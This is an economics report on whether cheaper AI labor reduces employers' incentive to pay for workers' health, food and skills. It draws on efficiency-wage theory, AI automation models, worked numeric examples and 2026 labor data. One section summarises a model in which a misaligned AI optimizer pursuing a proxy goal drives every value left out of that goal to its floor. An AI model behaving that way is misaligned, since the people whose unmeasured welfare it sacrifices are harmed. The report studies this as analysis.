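# When AI replaces labor: the economic reasons to look after people's health and skills

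## How production came to depend on people's wellbeing

Nearly everything economies have produced took human work, and how much work people can do depends on their health and skills. Hungry laborers dig slowly, sick miners miss shifts, and clerks who cannot read can do little office work. Employers and governments have therefore had a material reason, apart from kindness or law, to spend money on people's food, health, safety and training beyond the lowest pay those people would have accepted. This report calls such spending care spending. Economists have studied it in separate literatures on nutrition, wages, schooling and public health, and AI raises the same question for all of them. Machines don't need food or medical care, so a firm that gets its output (the goods and services it produces, counted at their market value) from machines may have less to gain by providing either.

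### Complements and substitutes

Whether the firm really has less to gain depends on how the machine affects the value of the person's work. Two inputs are complements when more of one raises the return on the other. They are substitutes when one can do the other's job, so cheaper machines lower a worker's value to the firm. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives an example of each. In an office that writes reports, analysts work with software, and better software makes each hour of their work more productive. At a public event, software that translates a speech live replaces the interpreter.

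The office example also comes with numbers. The firm starts with ten units of software, $A$, and ten units of analyst time, $H$, with equal weight on each. If the two are strong complements, a standard formula for output is

$$Y = \left(\frac{0.5}{A} + \frac{0.5}{H}\right)^{-1}$$

which comes to 10. An eleventh unit of analyst time adds about 0.48. Economists call this increment the marginal product of the analyst's time. Now double the software to 20 units and leave the analysts alone: the eleventh unit of their time adds about 0.86. The analysts have not changed, yet an extra hour from them is worth nearly twice as much.

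Suppose instead that the software could do the analyst's whole job, so that output is $0.5A + 0.5H$. An extra unit of analyst time adds 0.5 to output however much software the firm owns. An extra unit of software adds the same amount, so the firm has no reason to pay more for a unit of analyst time than a unit of software costs.

The value of spending on care follows from this. If medical treatment gives an analyst back a lost week of work, better software makes that week more valuable to the firm when the software and the analyst's work are complements. When they are perfect substitutes, the week is worth no more than the price of software that does the same work.

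Most technologies fall between those extremes, and a machine can replace a good deal of human work before wages suffer. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy with ordinary capital, people and AI. The key number in the model is the elasticity of substitution, which is low when firms can't easily swap one input for another and infinite when the inputs are interchangeable. In the baseline, the elasticity between people and AI is 2, so they are fairly easy to swap, but more AI still raises wages. It lowers them only when the elasticity is above about 3. The value of 2 is an assumption, so we can't conclude from the model whether AI will raise or lower wages. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, expected AI to complement some jobs but to substitute for human labor overall.

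### What a profit-seeking firm gets back

A firm that cares only about profit will still spend a dollar on a worker's health or skill if it gets at least a dollar back in extra output or avoided costs. For that to happen, the worker has to stay long enough for the firm to recover the money, and looking after the worker has to cost less than replacing them.

Food, pay and training are the three classic channels through which workers' wellbeing affects production. A laborer who eats too little cannot do a full day's work, so a very low wage can cost the employer more in lost output than it saves. A worker who earns more than the least they would accept works harder because they have something to lose by slacking. Economists call such pay an efficiency wage. Training builds skill, which is one part of human capital (the skill, knowledge and health that make a person more productive).

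Workers' health also affects a company's costs. South African mining companies began offering HIV treatment to their workers in 2002, before the public health service did. By the end of 2010, 1,149 of one coal company's 9,252 employees had tested positive and enrolled in its care program. In *The Impact of Company-Level ART Provision to a Mining Workforce*, Meyer-Rath, Pienaar and colleagues (2015) modeled the company's costs over twenty years with and without antiretroviral treatment. They estimated that treatment saved the company an average of about $950,000 a year. Losing workers was expensive because recruiting and training a replacement cost about $55,000, even for an unskilled job with a basic salary of about $10,000 a year.

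Four-fifths of the saving, however, came from lower hospital costs and lower payouts to employees who died or left through illness, each of whom (or their family) was due three times the annual salary. In the model, the saving disappeared if the company paid departing workers nothing, or if absenteeism was half the rate in the company's data. So a good part of the business case for treating miners depended on benefits the company had already promised them. If it had owed them less, a management concerned only with profit would have had much less reason to treat them.

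Other South African companies did similar sums. According to *Best practice workplace HIV/AIDS programmes in South Africa*, many of the firms that set up programs had first assessed the risks and predicted that treatment would pay for itself through fewer absences, hospital stays and deaths, and less recruiting and training. These were forecasts, and a review of best practice would be unlikely to include firms that expected treatment to cost more than it saved.

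Firms also provide some care that barely affects workers' productivity, because they compete with rivals for scarce workers. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) explains the free meals and laundry service at technology companies this way.

### Where welfare and output part ways

These economic reasons cover only some of what makes a life go well. Literacy and good health at working age raise output, but comfort in old age does so only insofar as the promise of a pension helps a firm hire and keep younger people. The coal company also had less financial reason to treat employees' families than employees themselves. When Meyer-Rath and colleagues included families, the saving shrank until the program only just paid for itself.

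Employers' economic reasons for looking after their workers don't extend to the many people without jobs. Most Americans have no job at any given time, the editor John Thomason writes in his introduction to Matt Bruenig's *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026). They include children, retired people and full-time caregivers, and they live on relatives' earnings, savings and public programs. A state may still look after children because they are future workers, but it is hard to find an economic reason of this kind for looking after the very old.

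Some parts of wellbeing, especially rest and safety, compete with output. A little rest makes up for the lost time because exhausted people make mistakes, but past some point each further hour off reduces output. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Amazon gave its warehouse workers more time off and paused discipline for those who missed speed requirements. An internal team called Project Soteria found that both policies lowered the risk of injury and asked the company to keep them. Senior leaders declined, according to *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labor committee (HELP). The leaders cited concern about "negatively impacting rate/productivity" and about on-time delivery. Another team, Project Elderwand, calculated how many times per shift workers in one role could repeat the same movements before endangering their backs.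 Amazon tested how a limit on repetitions would affect customers, then decided against it.

Amazon calls the report's premise flawed and denies that injuries have increased with speed. Even if the company is right about the trend, the trade-off could still exist, because better equipment and training can reduce injuries over several years even when a slower pace would have reduced them further. The staff report relies heavily on workers' accounts, partly because Amazon provided only 285 documents, but Amazon's own researchers used the phrase for the trade-off that appears in the report's title.

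The evidence from slaughterhouses is more mixed. In February 2026 the US Department of Agriculture proposed letting poultry plants run their lines at 175 birds a minute instead of 140, and letting pork plants set their own speeds. Unions and workers warned of more injuries, according to Bloomberg Government's *USDA Line Speed Plan Tests Guardrails of Worker Safety Agency*. The department's own study of pork plants found no uniform pattern. DTN Progressive Farmer's *USDA Proposes New Line Speeds Rule* (2026) reports that speeding up evisceration (the removal of the organs) raised the risk of injury at one plant and lowered it at another. Only one of six plants both ran faster and cut the risk of muscle and joint disorders. The study recommended that any plant speeding up its line also monitor worker safety and run an ergonomics program.

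### Output as a proxy for welfare

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when a powerful optimizer pursues a goal that leaves out some of what matters. In the model, the world is a list of attributes, all of which a person values. The person gives a machine a proxy goal that includes only some of them, and the machine pushes the proxy as high as resources allow. The paper's first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level.

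The proof is short. Suppose the process has settled while an attribute missing from the proxy is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some resources, which the machine could use to increase an attribute that the proxy does include. The proxy would then rise, so the process could not have settled. In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommender tell it to pursue ad revenue and engagement quality, though they also care about content diversity and the community's wellbeing. The total value of all four rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly.

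The theorem can be applied to a firm, with the firm in place of the machine and measured output in place of the proxy. The analogy is loose, because managers misjudge things, owners have scruples, and rivals compete for staff. Applied this way, the theorem seems to predict misery for every worker, but it assumes that every attribute uses up resources, so cutting one always leaves more for the others. Miners' health doesn't fit that assumption, because coal output falls when miners' health fails. A firm trying to maximize output will therefore protect health that contributes to production, up to the point where another dollar of care brings back less than a dollar, and miners benefit as a by-product. The assumption does fit a retired miner's comfort, and rest beyond what keeps a working miner alert.

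The worry about AI is that production will stop depending on workers' health and skill. Once a machine can do the miner's job for less, the miner's health no longer contributes to output and only uses resources, so the theorem begins to apply to it. How badly the miner then fares depends on where the floor is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a stronger result, in which pursuing the proxy eventually leaves the person worse off than any given level, but it requires at least one neglected attribute to have a very low floor. Workers' floors come from safety law, public benefits, savings and the other jobs they could take, though AI might remove those jobs too.

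### Three claims, often run together

In January 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that social systems have served people partly because they needed people's labor. Drago and Laine made a related argument about firms and states the same year. By October 2026 this concern had reached mainstream news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

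Arguments of this kind tend to combine three claims that need different evidence. One is that AI weakens employers' incentive to look after workers. This would be false wherever AI raises the marginal product of the people who use it, since their health and skill would then be worth more to the firm. The relevant evidence is what employers spend on people when machines or other workers can replace them cheaply.

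An employer can lose interest in a worker's health without leaving the worker worse off, because the worker may gain income from another source and pay for a doctor. Korinek and Stiglitz describe an economy where machines do human work and land is the scarce resource. Wages fall and landowners collect the gains, but a tax on land could fund payments that leave everybody better off. Where production harms workers, replacing them may even remove the harm. A packer replaced by a robot avoids back injuries but loses the wage, and whether that leaves the packer worse off depends on what other income they have.

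The broadest claim is that nothing else protects people. Other possible protections include laws, votes, families, property and the money people spend as customers. In *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, the pseudonymous writer cousin_it (2026) argues that customer spending would not protect people, because sellers benefit from demand only if the buyer can give something in return. A person with nothing to offer would be like a hungry lion, which no business gains by feeding. AI companies could trade with one another instead.

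Bruenig is far more hopeful about public welfare. Unemployment benefits, child allowances and public health care already support people who aren't working, and more productive technology makes such programs easier to provide. This is a good argument that the tools exist, but it doesn't show that governments would keep using them if most people no longer earned taxable wages. In the introduction to the essay, Thomason calls whether Americans will use them "another matter entirely."

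## How cheaper machine labor changes the return on looking after workers

When cheaper machines can do a worker's job, an employer gets less back from spending on that worker's health or meals. The employer then cuts that spending by an amount that depends on how the worker's output responds to it.

Call care spending per worker per day *h*, and write *q*(*h*) for the number of tasks a worker completes in a day at that level of care. If each task is worth *v* to the firm, the firm picks the *h* that makes

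$$v \cdot q(h) - h$$

as large as possible. Care normally has diminishing returns, so at some point another dollar of it no longer pays for itself, and the firm stops there.

*v* can't exceed the machine cost per task. If customers pay $5 for a task and a machine can do it for $2, having a person do it is worth only $2 to the firm.

A hypothetical worker completes 10 + 4√*h* tasks a day, where *h* is the dollars spent each day on the worker's care and each task is worth *v* dollars. Another dollar of care adds 2/√*h* tasks, worth 2*v*/√*h* dollars, so each dollar adds less than the one before. The best level of care is where that value equals one dollar, which gives *h* = 4*v*². The worker will not take the job for less than $20 a day.

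| Value of a task | Care per day | Tasks per day | Left for the firm after care and $20 of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $144 | 58 | $184 |
| $5 | $100 | 50 | $130 |
| $2 | $16 | 26 | $16 |
| $1.50 | $9 | 22 | $4 |
| $1.31 | about $7 | about 20 | about nothing |
| Less than $1.31 | nothing | no job | nothing |

When a machine lowers the value of a task from $5 to $2, a 60% drop, the firm cuts care for its workers by 84%. Care falls by a larger percentage because the firm drops the least productive care first, and much of the care it provided at $5 a task only just paid for itself.

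Care then drops suddenly to zero near the bottom of the table. At $1.50 a task, the worker still has a job and receives $9 of care a day. Just below $1.31, the firm would lose money by employing anyone at $20, so the worker loses both the job and the care.

The square root is only one possible shape. Some care is all-or-nothing, such as a vaccination that works out at $3 a day and saves two tasks a day. A firm will buy it as long as a task is worth more than $1.50. Machines could therefore get cheaper for years without changing the firm's behavior, but it would end the program once they pushed the value of a task below $1.50.

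The worker's $20 pay could also change, since it depends on their alternatives. If other employers are automating too, the worker may have to accept less. At $1 a task, the firm would have $14 left after spending $4 on care, so it would still hire somebody willing to work for $14 or less. More people would then keep their jobs, but with lower pay and very little care.

AI could also make care cheaper. If software cut the cost of medical care by 60%, the firm in the example would buy as much care when a task is worth $2 as it used to buy when a task was worth $5, and would pay $40 for it instead of $100. The amount of care the firm buys therefore depends on the value of the work relative to the price of care.

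### When AI makes a person's work more valuable

The top row of the table shows the case where AI complements the worker. Suppose AI takes over the tasks next to the worker's own, such as scheduling and paperwork, and this raises the value of each remaining task from $5 to $6. Care then rises from $100 to $144 a day, so a 20% rise in value leads to a 44% rise in care.

AI has raised demand for some human work, including the construction of data centers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, cites figures from the hiring platform Skillit showing that construction workers on data-center projects earn about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32% more than those on other builds. Part of that gap may come from the mix of trades. Electrical work makes up an estimated 45% to 70% of the cost of building a data center, so these sites probably employ more electricians,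 who may earn more on any project. The figures cover only pay, not whether contractors spend more on these workers' safety or health.

AI can raise a worker's output without raising the employer's return on looking after that worker. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), described in the economist David Autor's lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 453 college-educated professionals did writing tasks, some of them with ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 17 minutes on average, compared with 27 for the others, and graders gave their work higher marks. But most of them submitted the software's text with little or no editing. Noy and Zhang thought it unclear whether this pointed to AI replacing such workers or helping them. If the software can produce nearly the same document by itself, the worker finishes more documents a day but adds less value to each.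 The employer has more reason to look after the worker if the first effect is larger, and less if the second is.

### Wages when machines can do the same work

For a single firm the value of a task is more or less given. Across the whole economy it depends on how many machines there are and what else is scarce. Korinek and Stiglitz model this with one equation:

$$Y = F(K, H + M)$$

Here *Y* is output, *K* is ordinary capital such as buildings and equipment, *H* is human labor and *M* is machine labor. Because *H* and *M* are simply added, they are perfect substitutes. Doubling every input doubles output, and under competition each unit of labor, human or machine, earns a wage equal to its marginal product.

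At first the stock of capital stays the same, so more machine labor makes labor plentiful relative to capital and the wage falls. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that capital owners gain exactly what existing labor loses. Payments to labor and capital add up to total output, and a small addition of machine labor earns what it adds to output, so the total left for existing labor and capital owners is unchanged.

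In an invented example, output is the square root of the product of capital and labor, and the economy starts with 100 units of capital, 100 of human labor and no machine labor. Output is 100, the wage is 0.50, and people earn 50 in all. Adding 300 units of machine labor doubles output to 200 but halves the wage to 0.25, so people earn 25. The return on capital doubles, which gives investors a reason to build more of it. Once they have quadrupled the capital stock to 400, output is 400 and the wage is back at 0.50. People earn 50 again, but this is now an eighth of output instead of half.

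Wages could take a long time to recover. Korinek and Stiglitz cite work by Berg and colleagues (2017) in which capital takes decades to catch up after a big advance in labor-saving technology. Korinek and Stiglitz also describe a better case, in which investors expect the machines and build up capital early, so wages rise for a while before the machines arrive. If capital catches up slowly, employers would have less reason to spend on care for much of a person's working life, even if wages eventually recovered.

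Wages do not recover if production also needs something whose supply is fixed, such as land. Suppose output depends equally on capital, labor and land (the cube root of the three multiplied together), and all three start at 100. The wage is about 0.33. If capital and labor both quadruple while land stays at 100, output rises to about 252 and the wage falls to about 0.21, while landowners' income rises from about 33 to 84. Further growth in machine labor and capital lowers the wage more. Even if a land tax repaid the workers, it would not restore employers' incentive to spend on their care.

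Competition for land can also hurt workers whose wages don't fall. If rich owners bid for homes in the center of a city, workers may have to live farther out and spend more time commuting, which leaves them worse off on the same wage.

The model leaves out a force that might slow the replacement of labor. As wages become a smaller part of firms' costs, inventing labor-saving machines becomes less profitable, and inventors turn to saving on other inputs. Korinek and Stiglitz think the incentive to save labor could still be strong enough for the economy to pass the point where machines fully replace people.

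### What people earn when computing can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) takes the argument to its limit by studying an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work. Computers can then do an hour of any person's work with some finite amount of computing. Restrepo also assumes that the total amount of computing grows without limit.

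Restrepo's model separates bottleneck work, which an economy needs more and more of to grow, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. His examples of likely bottlenecks are producing energy and advancing science, while hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics are supplementary. As computing grows, machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people because the computing needed to do it is more valuable elsewhere.

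In the simplest version, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\right)$$

where *Q* is the total amount of computing, *H*ₛ is the number of people with skill *s*, *c*ₛ is the computing needed to replace one of them, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing. People and computers used to make each other more productive. Now their contributions just add up, and a person's marginal product is the value of the computing that the person saves. To take invented numbers, if an hour of bookkeeping takes 10 units of computing and a unit of computing produces $3 of output, a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour. Doubling the number of data centers leaves that $30 where it was. People in supplementary jobs that machines don't do earn less than the computing cost of replacing them. If they cost more than that, firms would automate the work.

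The labor share of income goes to zero in this economy because total computing power keeps growing while the part people supply does not. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. At the higher brain estimate, ten billion people would perform 10²⁸ operations a second, a negligible fraction of what computers could perform.

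Total wages are nevertheless at least as high as they were before computers. Restrepo proves this by imagining moving a small, representative group of workers to a zone without AGI, where they use the old methods. They would produce as much there as they used to earn. The model assumes that the economy already arranges production to maximize output, so moving them cannot raise the total. They must therefore add at least as much where they are now, and since wages equal marginal products, they must earn at least as much too.

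Restrepo's theorem makes a comparison with an economy that has no computing at all, so it does not imply that workers will earn more than they do today. It concerns the sum of all wages, and some people's pay can fall while the total rises. It also requires labor and computing to be the only scarce inputs. A zone without AGI would need land and energy and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them, which brings back the problem in Korinek and Stiglitz's land case. Restrepo responds that AGI would help expand the supply of both.

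How wages change also depends on what holds automation back. If the limit is a shortage of computing, each worker's wage moves smoothly, with temporary declines while machines take over some of that worker's tasks. If firms have plenty of computing but are waiting for better algorithms, wages change abruptly. A worker with the last skill that machines lack earns a large premium until someone works out how to automate it, and then the wage drops at once to the computing cost. An employer following the care formula would spend generously on that worker up to the day of the breakthrough.

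### Why the labor share is the wrong thing to watch

The care formula includes the dollar value of a task but not labor's share of national income. In Restrepo's economy, when a bookkeeper is ill for a week, the firm loses the value of the computing needed to do that week's work. The firm gains by paying for any treatment that would prevent the absence for less than that amount, even if wages make up only a thousandth of national income. An employer's interest in a worker's health therefore depends on the dollar value the worker adds compared with the price of care.

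This is mildly reassuring about the worst outcome, but it leaves workers with little prospect of improvement. Once wages settle at the computing cost, the economy can become a hundred times richer without giving employers any reason to spend more on a worker's health. If care needs scarce things such as land or a human nurse's time, rising incomes among the owners of computing could push up the price of care, and firms would buy less of it. The labor share matters more to a government that relies on wage taxes.

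Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's chapter, doubt that workers will gain. They point out that Restrepo's proof covers a different step from the move from today's partial automation to full automation. They note that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of people's jobs. They also worry that the owners of AI could become powerful enough to stop paying workers their marginal product. That would be bad for wages, but it would have less effect on the incentive to look after workers, because an employer who underpays a worker still loses the whole value of that worker's output when the worker falls ill.

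Thompson and colleagues' doubts about scarce inputs are more damaging. Rare earth minerals could limit growth whatever AI can do, and in that case more computing alone would not raise output as Restrepo assumes. Thompson and colleagues add that some work may have no machine equivalent. People watch athletes partly to see a human being struggle, which computing cannot provide. They do not think this threatens Restrepo's account of growth, since an economy could grow without replacing athletes. But it would matter a lot to the athletes, because their employers would still need them in good health.

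Autor's slides include a model that reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Jones and Tonetti (2025) treat tasks as strong complements, so the slowest task limits total output. Software makes up about 2% of US output, and with their numbers even infinitely productive software would raise total output by only about 2%. If some tasks always need people, those tasks become scarce, and the labor share approaches one instead of zero. Under the care formula, a firm in that economy would spend more and more on the people it could not replace.

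These models differ mainly on whether some essential task will always need a person, and we can't tell which is right from wage data in an economy where machines do only some of the work. For the next few decades, cost may matter more than what machines can do in principle. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for some of this work for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Where the machine still costs more than the person, its price doesn't limit what the firm will spend on the worker. That analysis covers only computer vision, though, and Thompson and colleagues also report that better algorithms improved language models as much between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have.

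### A smaller share of a larger output

The labor share has been falling for decades, and Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that this has raised wages. The average hourly wage is the labor share times output per hour. In a made-up example, if automation lifts output per hour from $100 to $120 while the labor share drops from 65% to 58%, the wage rises from $65 to $69.60.

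One can prove that in a competitive economy the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on how much capital there is per worker. At that level, a 1% larger labor share would reduce output per hour by 1%, so the wage would not rise. When the labor share is above that level, automation that lowers it raises the wage.

Autor and Kausik estimate that the labor share is above the level that would be best for wages in all twelve industrialized countries they study, including the United States, Japan and Germany. For the United States, a 1% fall in the share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) goes with a rise of about 2.4% in the average wage. They attribute 15.7% of the growth in real US wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. In the other eleven countries, the share rose slightly after 1995, and Autor and Kausik estimate that this held wages back.

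Autor and Kausik's reasoning is sounder than their estimates. They fit a standard production function, and their formula for the wage effect contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work, which changes with the unit of measurement. Counting capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars lowers the logarithm by about 7, which could turn the estimated gain into a loss. Their basic point still holds, though, because we cannot tell from a falling labor share alone whether workers have become less valuable to employers.

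The effect on workers depends on why labor's share of income is falling. Autor and Kausik assume that firms compete. They expect wages to fall directly, with no gain in output to make up for it, if the share is falling because firms face fewer rivals. Workers might then be as productive as ever, and as worth keeping healthy, but have less money to spend on their own care. Autor and Kausik also warn that a higher average wage can hide losses in some sectors, and that a falling labor share widens inequality when few workers own capital.

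### How far substitution had gone by late 2026

US workers' share of output in businesses outside farming fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). On a broader measure, International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' compensation was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, while corporate profits were a record share.

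Most of the fall in U.S. workers' share of national income happened before AI could do much office work. The share was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). The Federal Reserve's Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001 (EconoTimes, 2026, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*). Economists have blamed earlier technology, globalization, weaker unions and the growing dominance of a few large firms. Recent productivity gains may also owe little to AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says they predate it (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

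If AI were replacing people on a large scale, we might expect businesses to produce much more with fewer hours of work. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hours worked in US businesses outside farming rose by 0.2%. Output per hour rose by 2.4%, close to its average of 2.2% a year since 1947. In the latest quarter it rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, but quarterly figures vary a lot.

The November jobs figures are harder to interpret. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the government lowered its September and October figures by a total of 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4.0% because people had left the labor force, which shrank by about a million over the year, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*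 (2026). Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics read the report as a sign that firms were running out of people to hire. But people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed, so a low rate can't rule out some displacement. Rainey also credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs.

Average pay matters more for the care formula than the labor share does, and whether it rose or fell after inflation depended on the measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hourly compensation, which includes benefits, rose by 0.7% after inflation over the year to the third quarter. Hourly wages in the November jobs report rose by 3% over the year, less than the 3.7% inflation rate. So the average worker's absolute value to employers had not collapsed, but these figures don't show much growth either.

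National averages could also hide heavy losses in a few occupations or in entry-level hiring. In slides from March 2026, Autor calls the current conclusions about AI and job displacement "controversial." The data show that AI had not made most American workers cheap to replace, but they are little help in predicting how many will be cheap to replace in five years.

### How quickly employers could switch

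Forecasts of how fast AI will change the economy depend partly on how one expects organizations to behave. Many AI company chiefs predict that a century of progress will fit into a few years, according to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). Some economic models allow for growth that fast. Autor's slides describe one by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2025), in which AI improves the software and chips that produce better AI, and growth explodes if this feedback is strong enough. This result assumes that work in each sector has no bottlenecks, so that progress on some tasks can make up for slow progress on others.

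Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will change more slowly, which will limit how fast society changes. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They do not treat such bottlenecks as permanent, and they want institutions to reform so that the benefits arrive sooner.

This view has some historical support. Korinek and Stiglitz recall that firms bought computers throughout the 1980s, but national productivity did not pick up until the 1990s, after years of investment and changes in how businesses worked. Some observers see the same delay now. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI*, blames caution and bad recruitment. But slow progress so far is also consistent with a forecast of rapid change, if the large changes have only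 just begun. Autor writes in his slides that there is little research on how organizations adopt AI: "We know almost nothing about this so far."

The disagreement matters to employers before any machine arrives, because some care takes years to pay for itself. If a treatment costs $300 and brings a firm an extra $100 of work each year, the firm gains $200 if it keeps the worker for five more years but loses $100 if it replaces the worker after two. A firm that believes the fast forecast could therefore cut training and preventive medicine while its workers are still as productive as ever, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. It would have much less reason to cut the food that gets a laborer through the day's work.

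## Food, strength and the wage an employer can afford to pay

Food has the most obvious link to output of any care spending. In 1957 the economist Harvey Leibenstein built a theory of wages on this link, and James Mirrlees and Joseph Stiglitz developed it in the 1970s. Partha Dasgupta and Debraj Ray used it in 1986 to explain how unequal wealth can leave some people both malnourished and out of work. Dasgupta's *Malnutrition and Poverty Traps* (2015) sets out a short version of the model and quotes Alfred Marshall, who wrote decades before Leibenstein that "highly paid labour is generally efficient and therefore not dear labour."

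### Why an employer may refuse cheap workers

An adult's stores of energy grow when the person eats more than they use and shrink when they eat less:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = I - (R + E)$$

*S* is the energy stored in the body, mostly as fat, and *I* is the energy in the person's food. *R* is what the body uses at rest, about a fifth to a quarter of it in the brain. *E* is what the person uses for everything else, including work. Someone whose weight is steady eats *R* + *E*. A person who eats only *R* can work by losing weight, but not for long.

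Now suppose a worker spends the whole wage on food and puts all their spare energy into the job. *I* is then both the wage and the food, and λ(*I*) is the number of tasks the worker completes in a day. λ(*I*) is zero until *I* passes *R*. Beyond that, each extra unit of food adds tasks, but fewer than the one before.

The employer wants the lowest possible cost per task, which is *I* divided by λ(*I*). A wage just above *R* is a bad bargain, because nearly all of it goes on keeping the worker alive. A higher wage spreads that fixed cost over more tasks, until the extra food adds too little to be worth buying. The cost per task is lowest where

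$$\lambda'(I) = \frac{\lambda(I)}{I}$$

The left side is the number of tasks that one more unit of pay adds, and the right side is the average number of tasks per unit of pay. A raise lowers the cost per task as long as the left side is larger, and increases it once the left side is smaller. The efficiency wage in this model is the wage at which the two sides are equal.

Bliss and Stern, in *Productivity, wages and nutrition*, derive the same condition for an employer who chooses both the wage and the number of workers to produce a given output with the smallest wage bill. The condition does not depend on the amount of output, so an employer who needs less work hires fewer people at the same wage instead of paying everyone less.

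In an invented example, the body uses 1 unit of food at rest, and λ(*I*) = √(*I* − 1). An employer has 100 units to spend on wages and can divide them among many people or few.

| People hired | Wage | Tasks per person | Total tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no work done |
| 80 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 40 | 2.50 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 50 | 2.00 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.73 | 43 | 2.31 |

Hiring 50 people at a wage of 2 gets the most work done. If 100 people want jobs, the other 50 don't get one, even though they would gladly work for 1.25. The employer turns them down because each task would cost 2.50 at that wage. In Dasgupta's model, the people without jobs live off common land or informal work.

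In most labor markets, people without jobs can offer to work for less than those who have them, and pay falls until everyone who wants a job has one. Here, offering to work for less doesn't get them hired, so identical people end up with very different lives. Dasgupta gives the example of two people adrift in a boat with enough food for one. If they share it equally, both die, because each needs a fixed minimum amount to survive.

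Everyone can have a job if the land is productive enough. Once the employer has hired all available workers, it can get more work only by feeding them better. It then raises pay above the efficiency wage until another unit of food adds only one unit of output, which is the same rule as in the care formula.

### When a machine can do the task

Here too, the machine cost caps the value of a task. If a machine does a task for 4, an employer who has already hired everyone makes the most profit by paying 5, which gets 2 tasks a day from each worker. If the machine cost per task falls to 3, the best wage falls to 3.25. If it falls to 2, the best wage is 2 and the employer just breaks even on each worker.

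At a machine cost of 1.9, the employer hires nobody, and a pay cut doesn't help. At a wage of 1.5, the worker has the strength for only 0.71 tasks, so each task costs 2.12, even further above the price of the machine. In the earlier example, by contrast, the worker paid $20 a day could accept less and stay employed after their work lost value.

A 5% fall in the machine cost thus cuts the employer's spending on that worker's food from 2 to nothing. Across a real workforce the change would be more gradual, because people differ in size and strength and some would stay cheaper than the machine for longer. But eventually no wage, high or low, would make any of them worth hiring.

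Income from elsewhere can make a worker cheaper to employ than a machine. Suppose a worker gets 0.5 units of food a day from a garden, a relative or the government. The employer then has to cover only the other half of the body's fixed needs. The cost per task is lowest at a wage of 1, at which the worker eats 1.5 units and completes 0.71 tasks. Each task costs 1.41, so the employer prefers this worker to a machine that costs 1.9 per task.

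Dasgupta points out that people with income from sources other than work outbid people who have only their labor for jobs. It follows that the poorest workers lose their jobs first when machines get cheaper, and that a well-chosen transfer from rich to poor can raise employment and output.

However, the transfer has to grow as machines improve. In the example, a worker can compete with a machine that costs *m* per task only if they have at least 1 − *m*²/4 from other sources. This minimum is about 0.10 when the machine costs 1.9, 0.75 when it costs 1, and 0.94 when it costs 0.5. People could still find work alongside very cheap machines, but someone other than the employer would have to pay for nearly all of their basic upkeep.

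The transfer also replaces some of what the employer used to pay. An employer with plenty of applicants pays 2 to workers with no other income, but only 1 to workers who already have 0.5, and those workers eat less in total. So a transfer can get more people hired without giving employers a reason to pay them enough to eat well. People with other income might refuse to work for so little, but Dasgupta rules this out by assuming that everyone would accept less than the efficiency wage.

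### Subsistence in a rich economy

Stiglitz first described this kind of unemployment for developing countries. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that automation could also cause it, if the marginal product of low-skilled workers falls below their cost of living. Employers could not then create jobs by cutting wages, because people on such low wages could not support themselves and stay productive. The warning applies only if nobody provides these workers with basic services such as housing and medical care, which would let them afford to work for less.

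In a rich country, most of the fixed cost would be for things other than food. A cleaner needs somewhere to sleep and wash, and a way to get to work, before doing any cleaning. If these cost $60 a day and a robot can do the cleaner's daily work for $50, no wage is both high enough for the cleaner to live on and low enough for the employer to pay.

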